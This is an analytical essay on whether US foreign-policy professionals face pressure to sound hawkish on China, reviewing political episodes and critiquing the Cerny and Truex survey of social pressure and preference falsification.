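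The Washington Free Beacon, which published Gertz's article, later asked him to resign over an undisclosed financial transaction connected with someone he had covered. It also added a warning to the article. The article is useful mostly for its long quotations from Rubio and Thornton.

In May Rubio accused Thornton of "undermining" Trump by suggesting that the United States might accept North Korea giving up only some of its nuclear weapons at the start of talks. The State Department replied that her position matched that of Mike Pompeo, who had replaced Tillerson. VOA's *Senior US Diplomat for Asia to Retire* reported at the end of June that she would leave in July. The American Conservative called the objection to her "purely ideological", while the Washington Free Beacon's *Controversial State Department Nominee Retiring* attributed the delay to concerns that she had misled senators.

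Both explanations are probably partly right. Thornton lost a promotion and soon left a decades-long career, and her views on China were one reason. But senators are supposed to judge nominees, and opposing one because of the policies she would carry out is ordinary politics. Rubio also named specific acts that she could answer. His charge that she was undermining the president was weaker, because her department said she agreed with her boss.

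Being called soft on China doesn't always keep someone out of office. Years later, when Rubio was running the State Department, The Dispatch described one of his appointees, Darren Beattie, as "soft on the Chinese Communist Party". Rubio said Beattie had applied and gone through the transition office's process. Beattie had worked in Trump's first White House, and those who hired him evidently did not object.

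### Letters to the FBI and questions of loyalty

President Joe Biden appointed Dominic Ng, chief executive of East West Bank in California, to chair a council that advises Asia-Pacific governments on business. On 9 February 2023 the Daily Caller reported that Ng had held leadership positions in two organizations that a congressional commission considered fronts for a Chinese Communist Party intelligence service, according to Axios' *Democrats call on GOP to condemn Lance Gooden comments about Judy Chu* (2023). Six House Republicans took this accusation of disloyalty to the FBI on 15 February and requested an investigation. In a letter obtained by the Daily Caller News Foundation, they asked what sensitive information Ng knew and whether he might have violated the Espionage Act.

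Judy Chu, a California Democrat and the first Chinese American woman elected to Congress, defended him. Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican who had signed the letter, then questioned either her "loyalty or competence" on Fox News. He also suggested she should not have a security clearance or see classified briefings, as CBS News reported in *House China panel leaders denounce heritage-based attack on Rep. Judy Chu*.

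Chu called the remarks racist and the underlying story false, and she doubted that Gooden would have accused her if she were not Chinese American. The Washington Examiner's *House Republican doubles down after questioning Democrat’s loyalty to the US* says that, to justify the accusation, Gooden linked to a report that an alleged front group had named Chu an honorary chairwoman. When Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called the attack xenophobic, Gooden replied that Jeffries and Chu were exploiting race and called it "a sick display of disloyalty to our nation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP congressman questions her ‘loyalty.’* (2023).

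If Ng held a leadership post in a group that Beijing controls, it would be reasonable to ask what he did there and whether he knew who ran it. But such a post is weak evidence of espionage, and an honorary title is weaker still, because organizations give these titles to attract well-known people. Gooden's comments went beyond the evidence. Chu came under suspicion for defending Ng, and Jeffries for defending Chu, so objecting to the accusation was treated as a sign of disloyalty.

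Gooden's threat had little immediate force because members of Congress have access to classified material through their office. The same threat would be more serious for an official or consultant who needs a clearance to work.

The leaders of the House Select Committee, arguably the center of the China consensus in Congress, sided with Chu and rebuked Gooden within days. Mike Gallagher, its Republican chair, said that questioning a colleague's loyalty was "beyond the pale". The Hill's *Republican calls questioning of Judy Chu’s loyalty ‘out of bounds’* (2023) quotes Gallagher, who had worked in counterintelligence, calling Congress a "soft target" for Chinese influence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, wanted to hold the Communist Party to account for "specific activities" without stereotyping anyone.

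The case of Ng and Chu shows how easily a politician could accuse someone of disloyalty, which might well make other people cautious. But neither of them got into trouble for proposing a gentler China policy, so the case isn't an example of Washington punishing a dovish argument.

### Campaign advertising

The same is true of a 2022 House race in California. Michelle Steel, a Republican, ran ads with heavily doctored images and video to tie her Democratic opponent, Jay Chen, to the Chinese Communist Party. The Los Angeles Times notes that she was accused of McCarthyism for them. Steel's campaign attacked Chen for supporting, as a school board member, a Chinese-language class partly funded by the Chinese government. Voters could reasonably ask about that vote, but the doctored images could not help them judge it.

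Candidates have to think about such ads before they speak. Kuntz (2024) wrote in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* that politicians in both parties were wary of the label "soft on China". Congressional staff similarly told Chivvis and Miller that some members feared voters would mistake restraint for weakness. An opponent can attack a vote against a sanctions bill in an ad lasting a few seconds, while the member may need several minutes to explain the vote.

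### A letter and its reception

Some well-known people did argue openly for a milder policy. On 3 July 2019 Thornton, by then at Yale Law School, and four co-authors published *China is not an enemy* (2019) in The Washington Post. The four were the political scientist Taylor Fravel, the former ambassador J. Stapleton Roy, Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment and Ezra Vogel, a Harvard historian of Asia. Yang and Han (2019), in *Our Response to Open Letter Entitled “China is not an Enemy”*, counted 95 co-signers, and RAND reported nearly 200 signatures by early August.

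The letter opened by criticising China's growing repression, broken trade commitments and more aggressive foreign policy, and called for "a firm and effective U.S. response". But it denied that China was an economic enemy or an existential threat. It argued that the United States could not slow China's rise much without damaging itself, and that hostility from Washington would strengthen Chinese nationalists at the expense of moderates. It recommended helping allies to deny China control of nearby seas, since restoring American dominance right up to China's coast was virtually impossible.

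The China Project's *Is China the enemy?* complained that anyone who suggested a softer line on China, in Washington or on Twitter, was accused of being on the Communist Party's payroll. It quoted no example, and it itself called the people behind a rival letter "Neanderthals".

Much of the published criticism was ordinary disagreement with the letter's argument, though some of it was scathing. John Pomfret, a former Beijing correspondent, thought the signers had a paternalistic habit of treating China's conduct as a product of American policy, as though the Communist Party had no part in it. The essayist Tanner Greer had argued before the letter appeared that Chinese leaders saw engagement as a threat to their rule and said so, but Americans did not listen. Yang Jianli and Han Lianchao answered the letter's propositions in an essay. Fanell's rival letter, which had upset The China Project,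 urged Trump to continue confronting China. It drew 130 signatures, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Open Letter to President Trump Urges Him to Stay the Course* (2019).

The signers' later careers also make it hard to argue that the letter ruined anyone. Philip Gordon, who signed while at the Council on Foreign Relations, later became Vice President Kamala Harris's national security adviser. His expertise was in Europe and the Middle East, though, so his views on China probably mattered less to the people hiring him. Many other signers were tenured professors or retired officials, who risked less by signing than a thirty-year-old hoping for a first job at the National Security Council. The list of signatures doesn't show how many people in that position agreed with the letter but stayed silent.

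The same caution applies to Jessica Chen Weiss, the political scientist who complained that Biden's defenders answered critics by appealing to consensus. That was a poor reply to her argument, but it was not a penalty. She made her case against the consensus in *Foreign Affairs*, a prominent journal.

Lost funding is harder to document, because a donor who stops supporting a think tank need not give a reason. Donors did help build the hawks' side. Richard Mellon Scaife, a conservative billionaire, financed a study group in 1999 that brought congressional aides together with like-minded academics, and a participant told Kaiser and Mufson that its lunches sometimes felt like Blue Team strategy sessions. That shows a donor paying for views he liked, as donors usually do. Evidence of a penalty would have to show that a particular researcher or institution lost money because of a dovish position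 on China.

### The China Hands

Critics of these attacks often call them McCarthyism. The original targets of McCarthyism included the China Hands, American diplomats who had served in China during the Second World War. They had reported that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was corrupt and losing support, and that the Communists might well beat it. After the Communists won in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others blamed the diplomats for the "loss" of China.

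Loyalty and security boards repeatedly investigated two of them, John Service and John Paton Davies. The State Department dismissed Service in 1951 after a review board found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the dismissal had violated the department's own regulations. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed Davies in 1954 for lacking "judgment, discretion and reliability", but did not find him disloyal. Their accusers had treated their forecast of a Communist victory as a sign that they wanted one.

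After 2017, people again inferred others' loyalties from their opinions, but the consequences were much milder than in the 1950s. The government then had formal procedures for removing career officials, and it used them while American soldiers were fighting Chinese troops in Korea and for some time afterwards. Thornton did not get a promotion, and a year later she was criticizing the president's policy in a national newspaper. Ng kept his position. Gooden drew a public rebuke from his own party's leading voice on China.

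The recent attacks were cruder in one respect. The accusers of Service and Davies, both sons of American missionaries, pointed to the two men's reports and associates. Ng, Chu and Chen are all of Chinese or Taiwanese descent, and the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus' *CAPAC Statement on Rep. Gooden’s Xenophobic Remarks on Fox News* (2023) argued that Gooden's insinuation depended on Chu's ancestry.

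### The hawks' reply

Many hawks find complaints about silenced doves hard to accept because they remember being the outsiders. "It isn't politically correct to be with us," Triplett told Time in 2001 for its article *The Hard Liners*, when the Blue Team had perhaps 40 members and supporters of engagement still made policy. His collaborator Edward Timperlake promised that they would one day be in the mainstream.

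Triplett and his friends were outsiders, but they had a good deal of power. They had added limits on military contacts with China to bills, and they had helped write a Taiwan security bill that passed the House. They also earned some of the scorn. Inter Press Service reported in 2001 that the team had lost influence because people did not believe its wilder claims, such as a Chinese plot to take over the Panama Canal. Few of its activists spoke Chinese or had degrees in Chinese studies. But they were right that China's military build-up deserved more attention than most of official Washington wanted to give it.

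Fanell is the hawks' best example of someone whose career suffered because he spoke up. In February 2014, as head of intelligence for the US Pacific Fleet, he said publicly that China was preparing for a "short, sharp war" to destroy Japanese forces in the East China Sea. The army's chief of staff, who was visiting Beijing, said he had seen no sign of it. Later that year the head of the navy warned that talking openly about such a war would "unnecessarily antagonize" China. On 31 October the navy moved Fanell to a job as an aide.

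Navy Times' *Senior intel officer removed after controversial comments on China* (2014) cited two sources who attributed the officer's removal to alleged mishandling of classified information and a bad atmosphere in his office. *Pacific Fleet intelligence officer removed following investigation* (Slavin, 2014) quoted a navy spokesman as saying the move was "in no way related to his views on China". The National Interest's *Speaking Honestly about China's Rising Military Could Get You in Hot Water* (2014) raised the suspicion that the charges were trumped up and called for Congress to investigate.

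Outsiders cannot tell which side was right. Eight months passed between the speech and the reassignment, which makes a direct reprisal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fanell and Thornton were both officials with unwelcome views about China who also faced a specific complaint about their conduct. Each camp tends to believe such a complaint only when it concerns someone on the other side. Fanell's case is also a reason to take the hawks' memories seriously. The White House's 2016 order to stop talking about great power competition showed that pressure to use milder words could come from the top.

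The hawks also argue that some ties to China deserve suspicion. In 2000 Ronald Montaperto, a China specialist at the National Defense University whom the Blue Team considered soft, told Kaiser and Mufson that debate had become "very personal and very political". Six years later he pleaded guilty to illegally keeping classified documents from his earlier work at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Times (2006) reported that a prosecutor told the court Montaperto had met two Chinese military intelligence officers 60 times and given them secret and top secret information. Montaperto said he had been trying to collect intelligence for the United States. The judge, swayed partly by letters from current and former officials, sentenced him to three months in prison.

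Montaperto's guilt doesn't show that his analysis of China was wrong, and it isn't evidence about other people who shared it. But anyone who had dismissed every question about his contacts as a smear would have been badly mistaken. The Washington Times, a favourite outlet of the Blue Team, soon made the opposite mistake by describing the officials who defended him as "pro-China" analysts protecting their own prestige and influence, even though supporting a friend in court is weak evidence of a person's views on Beijing.

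The wider threat of espionage is also real. The FBI director said in January 2022 that more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and that it was opening a new case about every 12 hours (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). These figures count investigations rather than convictions, and the cases concern theft. They justify checking who pays an adviser, whom the adviser meets and what happens to classified papers, but not treating a preference for lower tariffs or more diplomacy as a warning sign.

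## What a survey of foreign policy professionals found about pressure

Members of Congress attacked Susan Thornton and Dominic Ng by name, but most people who work on China policy aren't prominent enough for that. If a think tank researcher softens a criticism of sanctions because a colleague might call it naive, nobody outside the think tank will hear about it, so the public cases can't show how common that sort of pressure is.

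Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed foreign policy professionals about pressure over China policy. Rory Truex is a political scientist at Princeton who has studied self-censorship. Michael Cerny worked at the Carter Center before starting a doctorate at Harvard. They circulated a full draft in December 2024. Truex was still presenting it in March 2026 with nearly the same abstract, according to Rutgers' talk notice, *Under Pressure* (2026).

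### How the study worked

Cerny and Truex collected names, including those of staff, fellows and part-time affiliates, from the websites of 102 American think tanks and non-governmental organizations. They found 7,841 people with valid email addresses and sent each of them up to three invitations from a Carter Center address between August and October 2023. Of the 685 people who responded, 495 continued through the survey, or 6.3 percent of those invited.

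In an experiment within the survey, Cerny and Truex promised anonymity to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. They asked the other half to type in their names and told them that researchers at Princeton and the Carter Center could see their answers. If professionals were hiding mild views on China, the named group should give tougher answers than the anonymous group.

Everyone then answered questions about themselves and about China. The question about pressure came last. Cerny and Truex had registered two predictions in advance, on 10 August 2023. They expected social pressure to make professionals overstate their support for containing China, and they expected younger and more junior people to feel it most.

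Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 professionals between August 2023 and July 2024, mostly by video for 30 to 60 minutes. Forty-five of the interviewees had expertise on East Asia, compared with about a quarter of the survey respondents. Cerny and Truex deliberately approached conservatives and members of ethnic minorities because few had answered the survey. The interviews therefore help explain what pressure feels like, but they can't be used to estimate how many people feel it.

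### Cold towards Beijing, divided on policy

About 86 percent of respondents held a somewhat or very unfavourable view of China. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, the weighted average rating was 33. A few interviewees disliked this kind of question because they felt warmly towards the Chinese people but coldly towards the government.

They agreed much less about policy. The table shows how the 273 people in the anonymous group responded to nine statements, in percent. Because the sample included few Republicans, Cerny and Truex weighted the answers to match the party balance of the Washington area, and the age and sex of people within each party. The last column shows agreement before weighting.

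| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Agree, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3 | 4 | 93 | 3 |
| In the long run, engagement was a failure | 28 | 29 | 43 | 25 |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" to the United States | 33 | 18 | 49 | 23 |
| Without rapid action to contain China, US and allied security will be in jeopardy | 34 | 23 | 43 | 32 |
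| The US military should defend Taiwan if China invades | 57 | 19 | 24 | 59 |
| There would be peace if China were a democracy like the United States | 37 | 33 | 30 | 38 |
| The US should restrict Chinese students' access to its universities | 17 | 20 | 63 | 14 |
| Covid-19 probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan | 49 | 33 | 17 | 30 |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78 | 9 | 13 | 90 |

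The answers on engagement are the most surprising. The 2017 National Security Strategy and the Campbell and Ratner essay had both treated engagement's failure as established, but five years later more of these professionals disagreed than agreed that it had failed. Cerny and Truex write that they were repeatedly surprised by how moderate the answers were. They slightly overstate this moderation in their text, where they put agreement that engagement failed at 23 percent and support for containment at 31 percent. Both figures are lower than those in their table, with or without weights.

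They also read a little too much into the Cold War question. They conclude that respondents rejected the idea that the two countries are in a new Cold War, but the statement was about whether the president should declare one. Someone could think a cold war had begun and still think it foolish for a president to declare it.

Cerny and Truex say their findings hold with or without weights. The overall pattern does, but weighting changes the results for some questions considerably. It raises belief in a laboratory leak from 30 percent to 49 percent and lowers support for cooperation from 90 percent to 78 percent. Only 56 of the 495 respondents identified with the Republicans or leaned towards them. If the experiment divided them in the same proportion as the full sample, about 31 were in the anonymous group, so a few dozen people account for much of the change.

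Cerny and Truex built the China Confrontation Index to compare people across many questions. It combines the policy questions with others about how serious respondents found China's military modernization, human rights record, economic competition and political interference. Each person's score is a weighted sum of their answers rather than a simple average, so some questions can count more than others. Cerny and Truex set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighting under which people's scores differ most. Questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together get large weights.

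The statement about a "whole-of-society threat" contributed most to the index, followed by those on containment, a new Cold War, Chinese students and engagement, and the question about military modernization. A higher score means a more confrontational outlook. Cerny and Truex checked the scores against the thermometer and found that people with higher scores felt colder towards China.

The index captured only 38.4 percent of the variation in the answers, because some answers were only loosely related to each other. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, seeing a "whole-of-society threat" correlated at 0.65 with favouring containment, but at 0.34 with defending Taiwan. One interviewee knew people with a "hawkish diagnosis, but dovish prescriptions", and others with the reverse. The index is useful for sorting the sample into rough quarters, but it is a poor guide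 to what any one person would do about Taiwan.

Views of China differed by party, as Lin and Ralston had also found. Respondents who leaned Republican gave China an average of 23 on the thermometer and those who leaned Democratic gave it 36, although many Democrats were more confrontational than many Republicans. Respondents with military experience and junior respondents also tended to hold tougher views. The result for junior respondents was not obvious, since young professionals are often assumed to be the ones who keep their opinions to themselves.

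Many interviewees rejected the word "groupthink", largely for the reason Sayers gave. Cerny and Truex tended to agree, though they thought the range of acceptable views had narrowed. They noticed that those who did talk about groupthink tended to hold views that had moved to the edge of what people in Washington would discuss.

### Who reported pressure

At the end of the survey, Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues "had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views" on US policy towards China. Of the 495, 108 said yes, 353 said no and 34 declined to answer. That makes 21.8 percent. (Elsewhere in the draft the figure is 21.4 percent, because the number of refusals has become 44 and the total 505.)

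The 22 percent figure can include professionals who felt no pressure themselves. The question included the words "or colleagues", so one bad episode at a think tank could lead everyone who worked there to answer yes. The word "ever" meant that respondents could also count pressure from the years when Washington pursued engagement with China. The question did not specify whether the pressure was to sound more hawkish or less. Cerny and Truex nevertheless write in their abstract that "roughly one fourth" of respondents noted pressure to sound more hawkish, which rounds the number up and adds a direction that was not in the question.

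In a follow-up, Cerny and Truex invited people who had said yes to describe what had happened, and about 75 did. Sixty described pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. The other 15 described pressure to be milder or didn't make the direction clear. So 12 percent of the whole sample described hawkish pressure. That is the share the evidence supports, but the true share is probably higher because about 30 people said yes and wrote nothing.

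Very few of the stories involved a boss giving orders. One respondent wrote a paper, and superiors who reviewed it suggested language that made China sound more threatening than the respondent thought it was. The respondent felt "significant pressure" but left the suggestions out. Another respondent had worked at a think tank that did not allow positive views of China, and an interviewee's boss had censored a piece for being too critical of current policy. But most people told Cerny and Truex they could speak freely at work, especially among close colleagues. They had often picked employers who shared their views.

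More often, people described a sense of who was getting ahead. Tough positions looked safest for a career, and those who still hoped to serve in government watched their language more carefully than those who had given up on it. One interviewee blamed the way think tanks raise money, saying that funders first want to know whether a researcher can influence policy. That influence depends on good relations with policymakers, so an analyst who criticizes both parties has trouble showing it. This is the nearest the study comes to evidence of a financial penalty, but it is one person's account of how the system works, and the interviewee named no grant that anyone lost.

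Some complaints of pressure are hard to distinguish from complaints about losing an argument. A respondent who gave briefings in Washington wrote that people "roll their eyes" at anything other than a warning about China. That may well discourage the next speaker, but audiences also roll their eyes at weak arguments. Another respondent described a clearer case of pressure, in which a colleague attacked the personal character of people who opposed defending Taiwan.

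People with milder views were more likely to report pressure. About 34 percent of respondents in the least confrontational quarter of the index did so, compared with 16 percent in the most confrontational quarter, though most people in both groups did not report any. Democrats (24 percent) and independents (27 percent) reported pressure more often than Republicans (17 percent), but the Republican figure represents only about ten people. Cerny and Truex suggest that people whose views already fit the prevailing line have little reason to notice pressure.

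Women reported pressure more often than men, and Asian and Black respondents more often than white ones. These simple averages don't account for the more moderate views that women and minority respondents tended to hold, so part of the difference may come from their opinions rather than from how others treated them. The sample included only 44 Asian and 15 Black respondents, too few to calculate a reliable rate for either group.

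The interviews suggest that identity did matter on its own for some people. Chinese Americans often worried that others would question their loyalty, as Lance Gooden had questioned Judy Chu's. One said it was "open season" on anyone of Chinese descent to the left of Gordon Chang, a commentator known for his very hawkish views. An interviewee with publicly known positions on China policy had received death threats. Some Black interviewees felt they represented their whole community because there were so few of them in the field. One said Black professionals "don't have many opportunities to mess up".

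The survey and the interviews differ on which career stage feels the most pressure. In the survey, reports of pressure peaked among mid-career professionals and declined after middle age. In the interviews, junior people seemed to feel it most, and mentors had told several of them to guard their reputations, while people near retirement said they felt almost none. Cerny and Truex's abstract lists the young among those under particular pressure, a claim that rests more on the interviews than on the survey.

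The tougher views of junior respondents are also hard to interpret. They may have been adapting to the job market, but they also learned about China while Xi Jinping was in power and may believe what they say. Cerny and Truex raise a third possibility, that people with milder views are less likely to enter the field.

A minority felt pressure to be less hawkish on China. Some survey respondents said others had asked them to "tone it down". One who worked in global development described an unwritten expectation to support cooperation with China on health and climate. Two had felt pressure to soften their criticism in case people took it as racist towards Chinese Americans. A couple of interviewees remembered that hawks were marginalized in the free trade era, which fits what William Triplett and others on the Blue Team said at the time.

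Experts in China face far greater pressure. Chinese colleagues told Truex that the same study there would probably find the same thing "on steroids", except that people would be too afraid to take part, The Wire China reported.

### What happened when people gave their names

In the full sample, respondents who had to give their names answered the policy questions in much the same way as those who didn't have to, and the two groups had similar scores on the index. The main prediction therefore found little support.

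The one possible exception was that named respondents were somewhat more inclined, by 0.268 points, to call China an enemy of the United States. Cerny and Truex print a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.036 to 0.500, which includes zero and would mean the difference could easily be chance. But the minus sign looks like a misprint, because 0.268 is exactly halfway between 0.036 and 0.500. Without the minus sign, the interval excludes zero.

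The survey also didn't support the prediction about junior people, because naming had no clear effect on them. Senior professionals became cooler toward China, rating it about 5 points lower on the thermometer and calling it an enemy more readily. This is odd if the cause is fear for one's career, since senior people in the interviews said they had the least to fear.

Cerny and Truex then looked at the 108 people who had reported pressure, and here they found a more consistent pattern. Within this group, those who had given their names were more likely to:

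- call China an enemy
- regard its military modernization as a serious threat
- want rapid action to contain it
- favour defending Taiwan

The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey experiment. If they are real, the people who feel pressure do respond to it, but the effect is hidden in the full sample because most professionals have no milder view to conceal.

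This result calls for caution because the group is small, with only about 54 people on each side if it divided evenly, and Cerny and Truex call the subgroup estimates exploratory. They charted results for 15 groups on three measures, and about two of those 45 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance alone. The pressured group stands out on several questions at once, but those questions partly measure the same thing, since people who favour containment also tend to see China's military as a threat.

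People also quit the survey when Cerny and Truex asked for their names. The anonymous group ended up with 273 members and the named group with 222. Cerny and Truex take this as a sign that foreign policy professionals are reluctant to tie their names to their views on China. They may be right, but many people dislike putting their names on any survey.

Doves may have been the most likely to drop out, which could skew the results. Suppose each group starts with 50 doves who score 2 on a five-point question and 50 hawks who score 4, so both groups average 3. If 20 doves quit the named group, its average rises to 3.25 even though nobody has changed an answer. That would match the smaller effects in the pressured group. The example is deliberately extreme because it assumes that only doves quit.

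Cerny and Truex believe that people with warmer feelings towards China dropped out more, but they argue that this should have pulled their estimates towards zero. Their argument makes sense if the people who left would have toughened their answers most. But the problem in the example remains and pushes the estimates the other way, and it is hard to know which effect matters more. Cerny and Truex also checked whether the groups still matched on background. The groups mostly did, although Asian respondents, university employees and people over 80 may have been slightly less willing to give their names.

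The order of the questions created a subtler problem. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but respondents reported pressure only after they had given their names or been allowed to stay anonymous. A dove who had just given a name might not want to report pressure as well. The named respondents who did report it would then be more hawkish, on average, than the anonymous ones who did, and comparing them would show an apparent effect of naming even if naming had changed nobody's views on policy.

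Cerny and Truex found modest differences in background between the two sets of people who said yes, and reweighted them to match using a method called entropy balancing. This can correct for age or party, but not for what people privately thought about China before the naming step, because nobody had asked them. Asking the pressure question before the random assignment would have avoided this problem, but it would have made everyone think about pressure before they answered anything else.

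The weak overall result has limits too. Respondents gave their names to two academics who had promised not to publish them, which is much less risky than testifying to the House Select Committee or publishing an article that a future employer will read. A professional could be frank with a Princeton researcher and still keep quiet in front of a senator's staff. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that most professionals disguise their views from everyone, but it leaves open how many do so when something is at stake. In the interviews, the vast majority said they felt able to be themselves, and the less hawkish among them more often described adjusting their wording than saying things they didn't believe.

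### Who the survey missed

More than nine in ten of the people on the contact list did not complete the survey. A low response rate does not bias the results if those who answer resemble those who don't, but Cerny and Truex could not check this because they had no reliable information on the age, race or party of the people on their list. People with a grievance about the China debate had an extra reason to reply, and people frightened of it had an extra reason not to.

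The most visible gap in the sample is the shortage of Republicans, who made up only 31 respondents, or 6 percent. Cerny and Truex reply that Washington leans heavily Democratic, that just 28 percent of Americans identify as Republican, and that their general results survive weighting, while the experimental effects become substantially stronger. But weighting only makes the Republicans who answered count for more, and cannot add the views of those who saw an invitation from the Carter Center and ignored it.

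Cerny and Truex are both Democrats, work at institutions with a liberal reputation, and have publicly taken positions that others would probably call less confrontational towards China. They acknowledge that this may have lost them some interviews, but say the conservatives they did reach were cordial and informative. Their reputation could also have affected the experiment. Respondents who knew who would read their answers might have been tempted to sound milder, which would offset some of the pressure to sound tough.

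As Cerny and Truex point out, the survey also left out anyone who had quit the field over China, so their figures could understate the pressure. Only 15 respondents worked for the government at the time, though 43 percent had some government experience. The results therefore describe the people who advise officials much better than they describe officials, and they hardly cover elected politicians.

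The answers date from 2023, not long after the Chinese balloon and the first hearing of the Select Committee. Some interviewees considered that period the high point of groupthink, while others thought that the worst had been in 2022 and that things were already improving. Public opinion has since changed a good deal. Kafura (2026) reported in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that by September 2026 more than half of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China. The views of foreign policy professionals may or may not have changed in the same way.

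The survey covered Taiwan, students, containment and the origins of covid-19, and Cerny and Truex report no results on AI. The share of AI policy researchers who feel pressure to endorse a race with China could therefore be higher or lower than 22 percent. Even within China policy, opinion ranged from almost no support for declaring a Cold War to a clear majority for defending Taiwan, and the risk of disagreeing presumably varied too. The study does make it plausible that some people who doubt that the United States must win an AI race keep their doubts to themselves, since many of them work in the same think tanks and hope for the same government jobs as the professionals surveyed. Showing that they do would require evidence from AI policy itself.

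## How people adjust what they say, and how doubt disappears from view

Few foreign policy professionals seem to state views on China that they don't hold. But professionals who spoke to Cerny and Truex described several ways of giving a misleading impression of their views without saying anything false. For some, this meant changing only their opening sentence. A few wanted to change careers.

### From careful wording to leaving the field

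Cerny and Truex call the mildest response discourse mirroring, which means phrasing advice in the prevailing language of threat so that people will listen to it. One interviewee would begin by saying that China was a challenge and that the relationship had many problems, which they believed but felt they had to say first to establish some credentials. Another first assured people in the administration or Congress that protecting national security was "job number one", because they would ignore anyone who dismissed their concerns. A third compared the technique to marriage, where you repeat your spouse's point before slipping in your own.

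Interviewees with milder views also tended to acknowledge the threat from China before criticizing American policy when they spoke to the researchers, even though the interviews were anonymous and the two academics had fairly mild views themselves. Many hawks were happy to call themselves hawks, but the milder interviewees avoided calling themselves doves, except as a joke, and preferred words such as "pragmatic", "balanced" or "evidence-based".

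Cerny and Truex think mirroring was the most common response among less hawkish people. This is their impression from the interviews, and they publish no count. Cerny told The Wire China that "the most common outcome is that people change their rhetoric".

Some people dropped certain words altogether. One interviewee called "engagement" a "dirty word", and several said that they or their organizations avoided it, especially around members of Congress. Organizations also relabelled existing programmes as ways to combat the "China threat". A survey respondent warned that using "cooperation" would also mark someone as a marginal voice. Yet more than three-quarters of the anonymous respondents wanted the two governments to cooperate on shared concerns. A researcher can propose joint work on climate change under another name, but colleagues who also favour cooperation may not realize they have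 an ally.

Others kept quiet. One survey respondent wrote that when someone made balanced remarks about China, many people said the speaker must be paid by Beijing, and concluded, "I don't speak as much as I would". Another pointed out China's concerns about the US military at a roundtable. The respondent recalled that the former officers there may not have used the word "naive", but that was the tone of their reply. Such a reply can discourage the others at the table as well as the speaker. Silence hides more than mirroring does, because a mirrored memo still contains the moderate recommendation.

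Preference falsification, stating in public a view one does not hold in private, is harder to detect. The interviewee who described "hawkflation" thought colleagues seldom misrepresented their positions on specific issues, but guessed that when they talked about China in general, they sounded about two points tougher than they were on a ten-point scale, so that a five would talk like a seven. Another interviewee said that people who don't know an issue well overcompensate because they are afraid of seeming naive. Politicians had the clearest motive. One interviewee said that being harsh on China was "a no-lose proposition" for a candidate.

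Listeners usually can't tell mirroring from falsification, because the difference lies in what the speaker believes. An analyst who calls China's navy a serious challenge may mean it and be choosing what to emphasize, or may privately think the navy is poorly trained and be misleading the audience. Cerny and Truex found no sign of widespread falsification, though in their experiment the people who had reported pressure fairly consistently gave tougher answers when they had to give their names.

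Many professionals avoided the problem by working for organizations that shared their views. This makes work more comfortable, but it can also separate people who disagree. A dove with mostly dovish colleagues may know the hawks mainly from their testimony and articles, where people are most guarded.

A few interviewees were thinking of leaving national security work. One described younger professionals as "just very disillusioned, burnt out and disappointed in everything". Others had stayed but accepted that their opinions or previous jobs would keep them out of government.

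People mostly adjusted what they said to sound more hawkish. Interviewees with milder views often admitted to borrowing hawkish language to be taken seriously, but the hawks did not report softening theirs to win over doves. A few survey respondents had felt pressure to sound milder, but the hawks in the interviews seemed comfortable saying what they thought. They apparently didn't need the doves' agreement, since even people with strong evidence choose their words carefully when they need an opponent to agree.

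### What a two-point shift can hide

In an invented example, 100 professionals fall on a scale of hawkishness from 0 to 10. The milder half, those at 3 and 5, sound two points tougher than they are, as the interviewee guessed, and everyone else speaks frankly.

| | Private view | Public view |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 3 | 5 |
| 30 people | 5 | 7 |
| 30 people | 6 | 6 |
| 20 people | 8 | 8 |
| Average of all 100 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
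| Share at 5 or below | 50% | 20% |

The average rises by only one point, but the share of people who sound like a 5 or below falls from half to a fifth. Nobody sounds like a 3 any more. The 30 people whose real score is 5 now sound more hawkish than the 30 whose real score is 6. Nobody has changed their mind, but a newcomer to the field would think moderates were a small minority.

If everyone exaggerated by two points, a listener who knew this could subtract two from every score. That doesn't work when some people exaggerate and others don't.

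People leaving the field would have a different effect. Suppose everyone speaks frankly but the 20 people at 3 quit. The average among the remaining 80 is then about 6.1, and only 30 of them are at 5 or below. An anonymous survey could reveal the views that mirroring hides, but it would exclude the people who had left and correctly show a more hawkish field than before.

These figures are made up, and the two-point shift is one person's guess about colleagues in general. The actual shift could be much smaller, or occur only in a few settings such as congressional hearings.

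### Why people hide their views

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that major revolutions take almost everyone by surprise because people hide their views. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the country stable and the shah secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the shah would survive. Kuran argued that people who disliked the government hid their views while the opposition looked weak, and so kept "even each other in the dark" about how many of them there were.

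In his model, each person has a private view, x, and chooses a public one, y. Both lie on a scale from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. The person picks the public view that gives the largest total, V:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold the public view. N is the satisfaction of speaking truthfully, and it shrinks as the gap between the private and public views grows. People lie when the gain in reputation outweighs the loss of integrity.

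The reputational benefit depends on what other people do. Members of a movement give each other company and support, so joining becomes more attractive as the movement grows. The first person to speak against a popular policy bears the full penalty. Each new speaker reduces the penalty for the next, so people with weaker objections become willing to speak too.

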